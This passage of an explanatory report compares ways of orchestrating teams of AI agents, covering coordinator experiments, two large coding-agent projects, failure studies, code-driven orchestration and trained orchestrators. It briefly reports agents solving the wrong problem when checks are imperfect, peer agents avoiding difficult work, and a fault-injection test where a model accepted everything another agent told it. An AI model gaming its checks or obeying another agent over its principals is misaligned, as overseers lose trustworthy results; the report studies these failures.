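Paliskara and colleagues tested more recent models, but their results are only indirectly relevant to orchestrators because they mainly compared one agent with several. Their "coordinator" is a single agent that receives every user's request and does all the work. In the teams they compared it with, each user has a separate agent.

In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. Their messages make clear which jobs matter most. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, while separate agents achieved 30% if they could message each other and 7% if they couldn't. Many agents in the larger teams never did anything. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share that acted at all fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

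Paliskara and colleagues then gave the Claude teams a lead with no jobs of its own, which is closer to an orchestrator. Teams with a lead did better at every size than teams without one. When the lead had instructions to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight also beat the coordinator, even if the lead could only give advice.

Results from a second setting suggest that knowing the priorities mattered more than having a lead. Four users each wanted a fix in a software release, and there was not enough time to test them all. Ordinary teams achieved about 80% of the best possible value. With a lead, a shared list of priorities and an early decision to drop the last fix, they achieved 97%. But Opus 5 agents that knew the priorities did about as well without a lead.

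Instructions also made a large difference at a simulated clinic, where each patient's agent tried to get an urgent appointment. Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70.5% of patients, against 84.3% for the coordinator. Three extra instructions, including one not to offer urgent patients an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the teams' rate to 95.3%. Changing the instructions could therefore remove much of the teams' deficit without changing who was in charge. This does not show that teams are better, because the coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions.

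Having a lead agent helped little with shared food orders and bookings. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that Opus 5 agents had failed and let only a lead check out, 47.4% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they changed nothing. Blocking checkout while an agent had unread messages raised the success rate to 73.1%.

### Two large coding projects

Anthropic and Cursor both ran large teams of coding agents in early 2026 and settled on different arrangements. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler without an orchestrator. Each agent chose its next task and claimed it by adding a file to the shared repository.

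This worked as long as the agents could fix different failing tests. Compiling Linux, however, was one huge task, so the agents all ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini changed the test so that GCC, an established compiler, handled most of Linux and the new compiler handled only a random selection of files. The agents then found different bugs in different files and could work in parallel again. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000 in computing costs, they had produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux for three types of processor.

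The tests therefore did much of an orchestrator's job by dividing and checking the work, which made the team heavily dependent on them. Carlini, quoted in *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*, warns that agents will solve the wrong problem unless the check on their work is nearly perfect.

Cursor moved towards central planning instead. Lin writes that the company at first thought planning ahead would be too rigid for a project with hundreds of agents. After the agents with equal roles avoided the difficult work, Cursor introduced planners, which could appoint sub-planners for parts of the project. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether the project was complete. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and combined everyone's changes, but removed it because it became a bottleneck. The workers could resolve most conflicts themselves.

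Central planning thus helped Cursor, but central checking slowed it down. A compiler probably also needs less planning than Cursor's main project, a web browser, because GCC produces the correct result for almost any test program. Neither company ran its project under the other's arrangement, so we can't tell how much the orchestrator mattered. Both companies were also describing their own products.

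### When the orchestrator is the one that fails

An orchestrator is one more model that can make mistakes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, analysed 3,211 debates in which agents ended with a wrong answer. Failures by a moderator or hierarchy were among the types that occurred so often that the researchers had to subdivide them.

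They also compared different set-ups on the same questions. Agents in a hierarchy switched back and forth between answers less often, but they did not give significantly fewer wrong answers. Access to documents helped far more, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions. A moderator can end an argument without knowing who is right, as when Seymour settled on the forged minutes.

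In this study, agents debated the answers to questions. The debates were mostly between open models, some of them very small. The agents did not divide a project or change shared records, and the moderator weighed answers rather than delegating tasks such as refunds, as an orchestrator would. The study shows that a central role can fail, but it does not establish how often orchestrators fail.

Specialist agents that follow instructions closely can make an orchestrator's mistakes worse. Meiklejohn describes MAS-FIRE, a 2026 experiment that deliberately introduced faults into agent teams. In one test, where an agent was told to accept everything another agent said, GPT-5 scored 6.3% for robustness, while DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model, scored 70.6%. Meiklejohn attributes the gap to GPT-5 being better at following instructions, including bad ones.

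### Program code as the orchestrator

In *LLM-as-Code*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose using ordinary program code, instead of a model, as the orchestrator. The code would control which step comes next, how often to repeat it and when to stop. It would call a model only for work that needs judgment, such as summarising a document.

Their simplest example is a report on eight web pages. A model running the process may fetch the first page twice, forget the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop of code fetches each page exactly once. Better models make fewer mistakes, but even rare mistakes add up over a long task. If a model chooses the next step correctly 99% of the time and nothing corrects its errors, it gets all 50 steps of a task right only about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰).

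This is the best argument for the proposal, and it applies to unclear accountability. In the case of invoice 4417, a program could require proof of payment before every refund, so the check would not depend on any agent.

Code can only enforce steps that somebody has thought of. Qi and colleagues accept that a model may be the better orchestrator for open-ended research, where nobody knows the steps in advance. Their design also keeps only a summary of each finished step. If the contract agent leaves the second delivery charge out of its summary, a program will pass the summary on just as a model would.

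In their experiment, a program controlled a single agent that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and operated a computer. The agent completed 86.8% of the tasks in at most 15 steps, while the same model had scored 72.1% on the public leaderboard with up to 100 steps. This is a large improvement, but the two systems may have differed in other ways. The experiment also doesn't test teams, since neither system had to coordinate several specialists.

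### Training a model to orchestrate

Other developers keep the model in charge and train it to orchestrate. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many ways of doing a task, and training makes the choices that earned high scores more likely. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) identifies five decisions an orchestrator could learn this way: when to create another agent, which agent to give a task to, how agents should communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop.

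The clearest public example is Agent Swarm from Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. Moonshot reports that Kimi K2.5 could direct up to 100 sub-agents over 1,500 steps, and that K2.6 could direct up to 300 over 4,000 steps. Zhang notes that nobody has independently reproduced these figures. The figures also describe the size of the team rather than how often it fails.

Training an orchestrator has an advantage over writing a fixed program when the right division of work is hard to predict. In Kim and colleagues' tests, the same arrangement nearly doubled success on one task and halved it on another. The developer of a fixed program has to guess which kind of task will come up, while a trained orchestrator could learn when to delegate and when to leave everything to one agent.

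It is hard to decide what to reward when training an orchestrator. If a task fails after 40 handoffs, one score for the whole run doesn't show which handoff was wrong, and even methods built to find the faulty step often miss it. A reward for working in parallel could teach the orchestrator to create agents that contribute nothing. None of the 84 works in Zhang's survey, which runs to May 2026, explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop, which is the most important decision in an escalation loop.

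A company can use both code and training. In Qi and colleagues' design, a program can query a model for the next stage and then follow one of several permitted routes. At the wholesaler, a trained orchestrator could decide how many agents read a long contract, while ordinary code enforces the handoff limit and the payment check.
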